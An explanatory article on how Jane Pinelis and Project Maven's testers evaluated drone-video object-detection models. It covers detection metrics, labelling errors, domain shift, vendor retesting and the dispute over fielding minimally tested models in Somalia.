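# Jane Pinelis and the testing of Project Maven's computer vision models

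## Who is Jane Pinelis, and what was she asked to test at Project Maven?

Jane Pinelis, whose full first name is Yevgeniya, is a statistician who specialises in testing military systems. She was the first director of test and evaluation for Project Maven, the programme the US Defense Department began using in 2017 to search drone video with machine learning. Test and evaluation (T&E) means measuring what a system does and judging from the results whether it is fit for its purpose. The American armed services had decades of practice testing aircraft and missiles but very little testing software that learns its behaviour from examples, and Maven's founders wanted such software in a war zone within months.

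### More video than analysts could watch

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted to deal with a glut of drone footage. A single drone could produce many terabytes of data a day, as Gregory Allen (2017) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. Adding another 1,000 analysts was not feasible, according to *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), Trajectory Magazine's report on a speech by Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who directed Maven.

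Work limited the team's first task to helping analysts with video from small tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to start with object detection models, which find objects in an image, draw a box around each and name its class. It had to organise people to label video by hand, find the computing power to train the models, and build them into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints.

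Col. Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who led the team day-to-day, said in 2017 that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, which he did not list, chosen with the fight against the Islamic State in mind. In the same talk, summarised in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he said he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. Testing the model alone could not show whether Maven had met that goal, because a model could find objects accurately in test images without making the analyst any faster.

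The intended use also mattered, because a system can only be fit for a particular purpose. Allen wrote that outside experts had advised the department to begin with a problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Counting cars seemed to qualify. But in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a 2026 extract from her book, the journalist Katrina Manson writes that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. Cukor said publicly in 2017 that AI would not select targets any time soon. Both can be true, since a model may help a person choose a target without choosing one itself. Still, helping with targeting calls for a stricter standard of testing than counting cars, because a wrong label in front of someone planning a strike could get a person killed, while a missed car in a tally does little harm.

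### The usual order of testing

The Pentagon normally tests a new system in a fixed order. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study of Air Force testing, describes this process for aircraft. The programme office writes a master plan that contains performance thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. Testers then collect data, and evaluators compare expected and actual performance.

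Developmental testing comes first and checks a component or model against its technical requirements while engineers are still building it. For an aircraft, it runs from single parts up to the integration of hardware and software. Operational testing then checks whether representative users can accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Only a system that passes both is fielded, meaning ordinary units receive it, and the military may take several more years to declare it fully operational.

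An object detector that draws correct boxes on nearly all of a set of stored images has done well in developmental testing. Operational testing is meant to catch problems that can arise when analysts use the same model in a busy operations room, such as alerts that come too late to be useful, or so many false alerts that the analysts switch it off.

Maven did not fit this sequence. It was one of the few cases known to the National Academies committee in which the Air Force had adopted AI in its major programmes, and in those cases the AI was added to systems already in use, outside the normal acquisition process. One of those systems was the Distributed Common Ground System, the Air Force's network for processing and sharing intelligence. The traditional sequence has no obvious checkpoint for a model added long after a system has reached its users. One speaker told the committee, "We are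 not classically trained to do this."

Maven also moved faster than ordinary defence acquisition, in which, Allen noted, one organisation defines what a system must do, another develops it, others produce and deploy it, and each finishes before the next begins. Maven's team labelled data, built computing clusters, trained models and gathered user comments simultaneously and repeatedly, giving analysts early versions so that developers could adjust their work. The first models reached analysts supporting real drone missions in early December 2017, just over six months after the project's funding began. User comments evidently helped the developers, but they are a weak substitute for measurement, because an analyst soon notices a false alarm but has no easy way to notice a truck that both he and the model overlooked.

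A machine-learning model also changes after it is put into use. Developers retrain it as conditions change, and each new version may behave differently from the one that was tested. For these reasons, the National Academies committee concluded that the old separation of developmental from operational testing fails for AI. Work's memo assigned the team labelling, computing and integration but not testing, although Work sent a copy to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees operational testing across the department. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Shanahan, by then retired, said that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI.

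### A statistician of field experiments

Pinelis has a bachelor's degree in statistics, economics and mathematics and a master's and a doctorate in statistics, all from the University of Michigan. Her official biography on the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics website, *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, lists the design of experiments and causal inference among her specialities. Causal inference means working out whether one thing causes another, including in cases where nobody could assign the subjects to groups at random.

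Pinelis was the representative of CNA, a research organisation, at the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. There she led the design and analysis of an experiment on integrating women into ground combat units. The Defense Department had told the services to open all jobs to women by January 2016, and the commandant of the Marine Corps had to decide whether to ask for exceptions. About 400 volunteers, roughly a quarter of them women, trained for months in rifle, weapons, mechanised and artillery units and then repeated a series of combat tasks under controlled conditions. According to Marine Corps Times' *Mixed gender teams come up short in Marines infantry experiment* (2015), all-male teams did better on 69 percent of the 134 tasks, and mixed teams did better on two of them.

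Those figures spread widely, but they seem to mix two counting rules, one for each side. The Marines' internal report, Marine Corps Combat Development Command's *Analysis of the Integration of Female Marines into Ground Combat Arms* (2015), counts 93 of 134 tasks (69 percent) with a statistically significant difference between the all-male group and at least one of the integrated groups, some of which had more women than others. The all-male group did better in 88 of those tasks (66 percent of the 134), and an integrated group did better in five. The press figure of 69 percent apparently comes from all 93 tasks, while the figure of two matches a separate count in the same analysis, of tasks on which an integrated group was better by 30 percent or more. The overall finding still holds, but the score depends heavily on which differences are counted.

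The comparison had a deeper weakness: many of the men came from combat units, while the women came straight from infantry schools or from noncombat jobs, so a difference between the groups could reflect experience as well as sex. The researchers tried to address this by including a platoon of men and women with no formal infantry training. The men in that platoon still shot more accurately than women who had been through infantry school, by 11 to 16 percentage points, which suggests that infantry schooling alone does not explain the gap, though other differences in training could contribute. Col. Anne Weinberg, a Marine official, told Marine Corps Times that the experiment measured how average female Marines were doing at the time, not how well they could do with better preparation.

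Scientific integrity mattered in practice in this study because people with power over the outcome had their own views. Before the Marines released the full data, Navy Secretary Ray Mabus had said that he saw no reason for an exemption. The internal report sets out the risks and leaves the choice to the commandant, deliberately making no recommendation for or against opening the jobs. The library record for Moore (2015), *Ground combat element integrated task force*, shows that the testers' own report is also public, with redactions, so outsiders can argue with its methods.

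Operational context mattered just as much. The large differences clustered in physically demanding tasks, such as long marches under load and moving casualties, and the Marine Corps Combat Development Command judged the risks of integration much lower outside the infantry. An average over all 134 tasks would have hidden this pattern. The command's analysts also warned that live team tests can mask differences between members, because they had seen men quietly take over parts of a task, such as lifting loaded packs onto a wall. Similarly, if an analyst working with a computer vision model silently corrects its mistakes, the pair may score well even though the model contributes little. Pinelis later co-wrote a book about the experiment, *The Experiment of a Lifetime*.

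She moved from CNA to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. As its test science lead, she managed a team that helped the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation bring statistical design into military testing. Statistical design means choosing in advance which conditions to test, so that a limited number of trials yields a usable answer. She then joined the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and went from there to Maven.

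### The job at Maven

AIAA's biography gives the fullest account of her responsibilities. She directed the developmental testing of four kinds of model: computer vision, which interprets images and video; machine translation; facial recognition; and natural language processing, which extracts information from text. Her team developed metrics "at various levels of testing" and used its measurements to recommend to Maven's leaders which models to field. She also oversaw operational testing and the testing of human-machine teaming, in which testers evaluate people and a model as one unit while they do a task together. She did research and outreach towards common standards for testing AI.

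This list goes well beyond drone video. Work had told the team to apply its technology to other intelligence missions once the first sprints succeeded, and to absorb existing AI projects across defence intelligence, which probably explains why the list includes translation and faces. The biography does not define the levels of testing. In general, a tester might score a model alone on labelled images, then check it inside the software analysts use, then measure what the analysts achieve with it. The public record does not show whether Pinelis's team divided the work this way.

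Her team made recommendations to Maven's leaders, who made the decisions. According to Manson, Cukor pushed to use minimally tested systems in active wars. Pinelis's position was unusual for a tester because she had an employer outside the Pentagon but worked beside the people whose product she was judging. The National Academies' *Workshop Speaker Bios* describes her as holding the post at the Applied Physics Laboratory while serving as on-site representative to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, whose office oversaw Maven. Working that closely gives a tester early access to models and a chance to influence them, but it also makes independence harder to secure. No public document explains how Maven handled this tension.

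The dates of Pinelis's work at Maven are uncertain. She joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office, in January 2020 as its first chief of test and evaluation, after nearly four years at the Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Edwards (2024), in *Jane Pinelis Promoted to JAIC Chief of AI Assurance*. She would therefore have arrived at the laboratory in 2016, before Maven existed, and she held other posts there before working on Maven. Her time at Maven falls somewhere between April 2017 and January 2020. Without a starting date, outsiders can't tell whether her team tested the models that went to analysts in December 2017 or only their successors. She was also not the only person to direct Maven's testing. The think tank CSIS calls her the inaugural director, and *Dr. Anna Rubinstein*, a profile from the intelligence industry association INSA,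 names Rubinstein as another holder of the post.

Nearly everything known about her remit comes from biographies of this sort, written to introduce a speaker or an official. They agree largely because they share text. Underline's *Yevgeniya (Jane) Pinelis*, on a site that hosts conference talks, repeats AIAA's sentence about the four kinds of model almost word for word. The differences in wording are hard to interpret. According to AIAA, she directed developmental tests and oversaw operational ones, while Potomac Officers Club's *Yevgenia Pinelis, Director of Test and Evaluation*, which draws on her LinkedIn page and gets her university wrong, describes her as leading both. The biographies are good evidence of what her job was, but they contain no scores, test plans or examples of models that her team advised against, and the Defense Department has not published Maven's test results.

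## How were the object-detection models tested, and what did the results decide?

The fullest public account of how Maven tested its models is a short case study in the National Academies' *Introduction* (2023), the first chapter of the committee's study of Air Force testing. It lists the measures the testers used and describes one fielding decision in detail, but gives no scores. It is partly an insider's account, because Shanahan sat on the committee after he retired, as a footnote to the case study discloses. The National Academies' *Committee Member Biographical Information* (2023) credits him with establishing and leading Maven.

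According to the case study, the first Maven team had no experience testing AI, and the Defense Department had no standard method for it. The team relied on the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Army and Air Force research laboratories and several companies. Pinelis moved to the Applied Physics Laboratory and joined Maven only after the project's first year. She would therefore have started in spring 2018 or later, too late to have led the testing of the models that analysts received in December 2017. This conflicts with Edwards's figure of nearly four years at the laboratory before January 2020, but the case study is probably right, because Shanahan was well placed to know when she joined his project.

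### Scoring a detector

An object detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, a number meant to be higher for boxes that are more likely to be right. The tester compares these boxes with the labels, which people have drawn by hand, and must first decide when a box is close enough to a label to count as the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover

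IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a label is 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and the model draws a box of the same size two pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 pixels, the two boxes together cover 120, and the IoU is 0.67. If the box is also two pixels too low, the IoU falls to 64 ÷ 136, or 0.47. Testers often require an IoU of at least 0.5, so the second box would fail, although an analyst would hardly notice the difference. The committee called IoU "more of a parameter than a metric", presumably because testers use it to set the threshold for a hit, and the same model scores better when the threshold is lower. The case study does not give Maven's threshold.

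The tester then works through the boxes from the highest confidence score down, matching each label to at most one box of the same class. A matched box is a hit, a leftover box is a false alarm, and a leftover label is a miss. A second box around the same truck is therefore a false alarm, and a truck that the model calls a car produces both a false alarm and a miss. Two ratios summarise the counts:

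Precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

In an invented example, a test set holds 1,000 vehicles, and the model draws 900 boxes, of which 720 are correct. Its precision is 720 ÷ 900, or 0.80, and its recall is 720 ÷ 1,000, or 0.72. Both figures depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. A higher threshold removes doubtful boxes, which usually raises precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. The table's other two rows, also invented, show the same model at different thresholds.

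| Confidence threshold | Boxes drawn | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 540 | 60 | 460 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Middle | 900 | 720 | 180 | 280 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Low | 1,400 | 840 | 560 | 160 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

A false alarm takes only a moment to dismiss, but an analyst who dismisses hundreds will start to ignore the boxes, including the correct ones. An analyst who relies on the boxes may also never search the rest of the screen, and so overlook whatever the model missed. The best threshold depends on the job. A person checking a road for an ambush might put up with many false alarms to avoid one miss, whereas in targeting a false alarm could contribute to an attack on the wrong people. If the analyst only needs a total, the two errors partly cancel, so 900 boxes is just 10 percent short of the true count even though the model missed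 28 percent of the vehicles.

Maven's testers also used F-scores and mean average precision. The common F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.76 for the middle row. It weights false alarms and misses equally, which may not suit the mission. Average precision summarises performance on one class across all thresholds, and mean average precision is the average over all classes. Mean average precision is useful for ranking models, but it can hide a serious failure. With 38 classes, the number Cukor gave in 2017, a drop from 0.80 to zero in one class's average precision would lower the mean by only about 0.02.

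Scoring each image separately can also hide a fault that occurs only in video. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson says the first models in Somalia assessed each frame separately, so boxes flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. For example, a model that finds the same seven of ten trucks in every frame has the same recall as one that finds all ten trucks in seven frames out of ten and none in the other three. But an analyst would never see a box on three of the trucks with the first model, and would see all the boxes blink on and off with the second.

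### Comparing vendors' models

Maven bought algorithms from companies and adapted them by training them on Defense Department data. Each vendor supplied its own test results, but Maven's team insisted on retesting every model on labelled data that the vendor had never seen. A model can do well on familiar images but poorly on new ones, and a vendor has a commercial reason to report its best result.

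Kari Bingen, then a senior Pentagon intelligence official, spoke in June 2019 about the need for confidence in models from the private sector. She also wanted to understand "what's going on under the hood", Curran reported for the news site MeriTalk. A withheld test set helps with confidence but does little for understanding, because it shows how often a model is right without explaining why.

Maven's testers built test harnesses, software that runs a model on stored data and calculates its accuracy and other metrics. In 2020, the JAIC, Pinelis's next employer, described how its own harness would score vendors' models on representative data and help its testers recommend which to field. At Maven, one developer's tools cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, according to the National Academies. This greatly helped a project working in 90-day sprints, because a test lasting months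 could continue after the sprint that produced the model had ended.

If vendors use fast scoring to test many versions of a model against the same images, they may end up fitting the model to the test. They never see the images, but they learn a little from each score about what works on that set. Keeping some labelled data in reserve helps reduce this risk. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) advises testers to save data for later use because their first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong. The case study does not report how often Maven renewed its test sets.

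Later versions of a model usually needed shorter tests than the first few updates, although the length depended on how much the developers had changed. Shortening the tests is sensible when updates are small and the testers have experience, but it assumes that someone can tell in advance which updates are small.

### From the model to the mission

The tools that made Maven's evaluations fast measured a model's accuracy in isolation. The committee found that these tools did not yet test the whole system, including the effects of connecting a model to other software.

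The next level of testing therefore puts the model inside the software that analysts use. Pinelis (2021) listed what to check at this stage in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a set of slides from her later job at the JAIC: whether the system does its intended work, how reliably, whether it can exchange data with other systems and run alongside them, and how secure it is. Maven had an Integration Lab for such tests and followed them with "live-fly" tests, presumably on video from aircraft in flight. Yet Manson told Hendrix that the first models in Somalia did not connect well with the older systems there, so the early integration work was either incomplete or too late.

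Testers then have to evaluate the analyst and the model together. Software that performs well alone can still fail at this stage. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a program for aerial dogfights that beat a human pilot in simulation. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft, the test pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel behaviour that had excited its developers, the defence researcher Josh Wallin said in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

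The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) offers a criterion for this level: the human and the AI together should perform better than the human alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the pair. Checking this requires testing the pair, because separate scores don't show how well the two work together. Suppose that an analyst working alone finds 700 of the 1,000 vehicles in the invented test set, while the model finds 720. If the analyst accepts every correct box and keeps searching as carefully as before, the pair could find anywhere from 720 to all 1,000, depending on how many vehicles both miss. If the analyst stops searching or rejects correct boxes, the total could be lower than 720.

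Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled with the first of these comparisons, whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human analysts. Team members also argued that the comparison was unfair, since a model could scan far more territory than any person and pass on what it found for checking. That is a reasonable defence of the model's usefulness, but the team still needed a baseline, such as how much territory the same number of analysts could cover without the model. The committee acknowledged that such measures are difficult to devise and that early models often do worse than whatever they replace.

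Testing of models together with their operators seems to have remained weak long after Pinelis left Maven. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argued that testers had focused on the technical product and neglected how it fits with its operators. In *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the Department of Defense now asks for developmental testing to include human-machine teaming, reasoning that problems found late lead to costly rework.

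The last level of testing, the mission level, examines whether a unit does its job better with the system than without it, which is very hard to determine from real operations. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Working with the monitoring group Airwars, he compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's arrival in December 2017. Alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum count of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

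Most of that increase reflects the larger number of strikes, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate would have killed about 60 civilians. The rest may not be due to AI either. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so strikes there no longer had to meet a near-certainty standard. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore cannot show that Maven caused deaths, but they also do not support the claim that it prevented them.

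### What the scores decided

Maven had benchmarks for its models but no formal performance requirements, so no particular score counted as a pass. After data checks, model tests, the Integration Lab and live-fly tests, a model's acceptance depended mainly on whether Maven's team and the users agreed that it had performed adequately in operational conditions. None of these users had worked with AI before or knew how to interpret the metrics, so Maven staff explained the results in terms that mattered to them. This helped the users, but it also made them depend on the project to explain how good its own models were.

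The case study describes one occasion, between 2019 and 2020, when Maven's team held back a model because of its test results. Every earlier update to a computer vision model already in the field had improved on all the metrics. This one scored worse than the version it was meant to replace, and further tests with additional data did not change the result. The users needed the update immediately, but the team chose to wait until they could explain the drop rather than assume that something was wrong with the test and field the model anyway.

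The test result was correct. The vendor had lost several important data scientists, and their replacements, who knew the model less well, had delivered an update without testing it enough. After more training and another round of tests, the improved model went into the field.

This is good evidence that test scores outweighed an urgent request at least once. The withheld test set mattered because the vendor's own testing had not prevented the bad update. The case also shows why testers with no fixed pass mark should keep comparing each version with the last. But the committee chose the story to show the value of rigorous testing, and one success doesn't show how many weak models got through. The case study does not identify who made the decision or say that Pinelis was involved, and she left for the JAIC in January 2020. No public source records how often Maven's leaders followed the fielding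 recommendations mentioned in her AIAA biography.

### The dispute over early fielding

Cukor wanted to get models into use sooner. Manson calls his push to use minimally tested systems in active wars one of his most controversial decisions. He argued that only use in combat would improve unfinished models and teach fighters to work with them and trust them. He was also impatient with procedure. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor would not have his team break the law but minded less if they broke policy.

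The models' use in Somalia offers some support for his view. Analysts there soon stopped using the first models, which flickered and marked far too much. Maven then sent someone who understood their work to sit with them and adjust the software. Among other things, they had to decide whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. They would not have discovered that problem by looking at a precision score. Eventually a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and some doubters on Maven's own team began to change their minds.

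The same episode can also be used as evidence against him. A Lawfare review of Manson's book says the special operators found the first software useless and disconnected it, so early fielding at first damaged the trust in Maven that it was supposed to build. A few analysts watching recorded video would have noticed the flicker within minutes, without the software being used in a war. The person in the bushes is one correct detection, with no count of the false alarms and misses around it. Manson says the technology remained unreliable for years afterwards.

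Advocates of testing first also point to the harm caused by problems discovered late in other fields. According to AFCEA, Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, told a conference that 36 fighter pilots died in one three-year period of her service because of problems that testing could have detected. She blamed faults such as poor interaction between pilot and aircraft. Drone analysts don't face this danger themselves, but their work may put people under the drone at risk.

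The National Academies committee recommended that any system able to lead directly to lethal effects should pass an operational test before each substantial update reaches the field. It suggested that testers could do this quickly, in a realistic simulation if necessary, so the recommendation need not bring back the years-long sequence that Cukor wanted to avoid. Shanahan has taken a similar position since retiring. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told an audience that testing must continue throughout a system's life and that AI goes stale without frequent updates, but that rushing it into the field to beat China would be risky.

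Cukor was right that some faults appear only in use, as advocates of continuous testing accept. But that does not justify skipping tests that would catch other faults beforehand. His argument is most persuasive when a model helps count vehicles and an analyst checks its work, and much weaker when the model's output may guide a strike.

No public source records what Pinelis thought of Cukor's approach at the time, and her later remarks are too general to settle the question. At the JAIC in 2020, she favoured an agile process in which "you keep iterating until the product is good enough", according to MeriTalk's *JAIC TE&A Chief Says GSA CoE Helping With Repeatable Testing Tech*. She also called for evaluating models early in development, on a panel with Cummings.

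## Why did operational video and its labels make test scores hard to trust?

Maven's team struggled to label video correctly and to get test video that resembled what drones filmed later. Without both, a model's score on a withheld test set doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in use.

### What the drones filmed

Maven started with the small ScanEagle drone and the larger Gray Eagle and Reaper. Their cameras move constantly, so one truck can appear from above and then from the side, and it looks smaller or larger as the drone changes height or its operator zooms. Trees, walls and shadows hide parts of it. Many drones also switch between daylight and infrared cameras, which produce very different pictures of the same truck. Allen listed altitude, view angle, image resolution and the density of objects among the conditions that Maven's training data had to cover.

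Small labeling errors also affect scores more when objects are small. In the earlier example, a shift of two pixels horizontally and two vertically on a vehicle 10 pixels across cut the IoU to 0.47, too low to count as a hit. The same shift on a vehicle 100 pixels across gives an IoU of 0.92. At high altitude, a slightly careless label can therefore cause a correct detection to be scored as both a miss and a false alarm.

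Sensor noise, dropped data and faulty equipment add to the difficulty. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), researchers do not yet understand in theory how corrupted data affects many AI models, and the failures are often counterintuitive.

Maven's team first had to get usable video. Manson told The Wire China that the military had several years of stored footage, but that it was old and the team could not integrate it with current systems. The team had to persuade other units to supply a steady flow of new video, some of it from helicopters. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), by contrast, reported that the team trained its models on thousands of hours of archived battlefield video from the Middle East. The two accounts may describe different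 archives. Both suggest that the team used whatever video it could get, rather than a sample chosen to represent the places where the models would be used.

### Who drew the labels

People had to label more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, and the team hoped to reach 1 million by the end of January 2018, according to Allen. Only people with the right clearance can view classified video, which limited who could do this work. In the Department of Defense summary of his 2017 talk, Cukor called data preparation "inherently governmental" and said that analysts and engineers were cleaning up the data. A labelling company would provide services on unclassified and classified networks so that the department's own workforce could draw the labels. But Work wanted to save the time of the analysts who could best recognise a vehicle from a few dozen pixels.

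Manson told The Wire China that the team tried volunteers from the armed services, but their labels were not good or consistent enough. Some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed success.

The Intercept (2019), which obtained internal emails, reported that Google, then a Maven contractor, sent some raw wide-area images to CrowdFlower for labeling in October 2017. CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, paid online workers around the world to do small tasks. One of its account executives confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The imagery was presumably unclassified, but the secrecy still made labeling harder, because a worker who does not know the purpose of a label depends entirely on written instructions to decide whether to draw a box around a burnt-out car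 or the back half of a truck. The work began to show results over the following month, as engineers wrote better guidelines.

Manson suggests that Scale AI, a labelling company in which Meta has since taken a 49 percent stake, also owes much of its rise to Cukor. Her extract gives no figures for the number of images Scale labelled for Maven or the accuracy of its labels.

Labelling is still a large expense. In September 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs Maven's computer vision work, awarded a labelling contract to the start-up Enabled Intelligence, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The contract is worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, and NGA plans to use it for other programmes as well as Maven. NGA officials told Breaking Defense that it was the US government's largest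 AI labelling project to date. Manson says problems with Maven's labels persist.

### How wrong labels change a score

The earlier model found 720 of 1,000 vehicles, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.72. Suppose the annotators overlooked 100 of those 1,000 vehicles and the tester does not know it.

If the labelers overlooked vehicles at random, the model will have found about 72 of those 100 unlabeled vehicles. The tester has no labels to match with these 72 correct boxes and counts them as false alarms, so measured precision falls to 0.72. Measured recall does not change, because the model found about the same share of the unlabeled vehicles as of the labeled ones.

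But people mostly overlook vehicles that are small, dark or half under a tree, and a model tends to miss those too. If the model also misses all 100 overlooked vehicles, the tester never counts those misses, and measured recall rises to 0.80.

| Labels | Vehicles labelled | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,000 | 720 | 180 | 280 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
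| 100 missing at random | 900 | 648 | 252 | 252 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 100 missing that the model also missed | 900 | 720 | 180 | 180 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Shared misses are the more dangerous error because they make the model look better than it is and hide its weakness on hard cases. They can also reverse a comparison between vendors. Suppose a rival model finds the same 720 vehicles plus 50 of the 100 that the annotators overlooked, with the same 180 false alarms. It is better on both measures, with a true precision of 0.81 and a true recall of 0.77. But its 50 extra finds count as false alarms when scored against the faulty labels, so its measured precision is 0.76 and its measured recall is 0.80. It therefore appears equal to the weaker model on recall and worse on precision.

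Testers can reduce these scoring errors by rechecking the false alarms, starting with those that have the highest confidence scores. This would recover many of the correct boxes, including the rival's 50 extra finds, but it cannot reveal a vehicle that the annotators and every model missed. To detect those misses, testers need an independent count, which they could get by driving a known number of vehicles under the drone.

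Shared misses are especially likely if people make labels by correcting a model's output. In the first trials, in December 2017, analysts corrected the model when it misidentified an object, which helped it learn, according to Government Executive. This is a quick way to get labels, but it tends to leave objects the model missed unlabelled. Hasty review makes the labels worse. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If testers treated approvals like these as labels, they would largely be scoring the model against its own output.

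### When the place or the light changes

Even with perfect labels, a test score may not hold for other video because of domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 vehicles in the test video appear by day and 200 at dusk, and that the model finds 640 of the daytime vehicles and 80 of those at dusk. Its recall is 0.80 by day, 0.40 at dusk and 0.72 overall. A unit then uses the model where half the vehicles appear at dusk. If recall in each condition stays the same, the model finds 400 of 500 vehicles by day and 200 of 500 at dusk, so its overall recall falls to 0.60.

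The same model scores lower because the mix of conditions has changed. A tester could have predicted the drop from separate scores for day and dusk, but not from the average alone. If the test set had contained no dusk video, nobody could have calculated the new figure.

Precision can also fall when there are fewer vehicles to find. Suppose the model's 180 false alarms came from rocks, shadows and other background, and a drone now films the same amount of land with only 100 vehicles on it. The model finds 72 of them, so its recall is still 0.72, but it also draws about 180 false boxes, so its precision drops from 0.80 to 0.29. Surveillance video often shows long stretches with little of interest, so a test set of clips full of vehicles can make a model look far more precise than it will be when analysts use it.

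The National Academies committee wanted training data to be sound, with each sample a legitimate example of what the model will encounter, and complete, with samples covering the full range of conditions. Completeness is much harder to achieve because rare events are difficult to film and nobody can film events that have not happened yet. Developers can fill some gaps with simulated images, but they must first identify the gaps. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, still holds that machine-learning models are reliable only where operating conditions are consistent with their training.

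After developers retrain a model for new conditions, testers need to run regression tests, which check that the update has not broken anything that worked before. A model retrained for snow may do worse in the desert, and a test set of only snow footage would not reveal this.

### Many frames, few flights

Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly alike. The 1,000 labels in a test set might belong to only 20 trucks, each labelled in 50 frames. If the model misses one truck every time because of its unusual shape, the tester records 50 misses with the same cause.

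Survey statisticians have a standard formula for estimating how many independent observations such a sample is worth:

Effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of observations, m is the number from each flight, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same flight. ρ is 0 if results from the same flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if they are all the same. Suppose testers have 1,000 sightings of vehicles from each of ten flights, and ρ is 0.1. The 10,000 sightings then give only as much information as about 99 independent ones. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a recall of 0.72 would have a margin of error of about 0.01 with 10,000 independent sightings, but about 0.09 with 99.

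Labelling more frames from the same flights barely helps. At this correlation, ten flights can never provide more information than 100 independent sightings, however many frames the testers label, so they need more flights. This limit matters when two vendors' models differ by a few points. Running both models on the same flights makes the comparison more precise, but it does not show whether the one that scored higher would also do so elsewhere.

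Similar frames can also end up in both the training and test data. If developers shuffle all the frames and set a fifth aside for testing, nearly every test frame will closely resemble one in the training set. A model can then score well because it has learned a particular road and the trucks on it. A vendor could truthfully say that it had not trained its model on the test images, even if it had used the frames just before and after them. Testers should keep whole flights out of training, and preferably whole places and dates. Outsiders cannot tell whether Maven's team did this.

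### How the models did in use

The earliest public accuracy figures come from the December 2017 trials, in which analysts used Maven's software on video from a ScanEagle at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. After a few days, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 percent of the time, Government Executive reported. After just over a week and six updates, that had risen to around 80 percent. Shanahan explained that the location had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, and some unfamiliar animals.

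This is good evidence of domain shift and of how quickly retraining can help. But Government Executive does not define a correct identification, so the 80 percent could be precision, recall or something else. Some of the improvement may also have been specific to that location.

Manson gives a bleaker account of the early models. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), she said they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. Developers had first trained the models on civilian pictures, including wedding cakes and bridal veils. Some operators in Somalia who had switched the software off later began to find it helpful, but even then more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus.

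That figure and the Pentagon's 80 percent could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model can find most of the real objects and still draw more false boxes than correct ones, as in the example of the nearly empty land. The figures may also come from different places and versions of the model. A model like this can still be useful. Manson told Texas Public Radio that one quickly detected a farmer crossing a field that American forces were about to strike. People took about 40 seconds to notice him, and they called off the strike in time.

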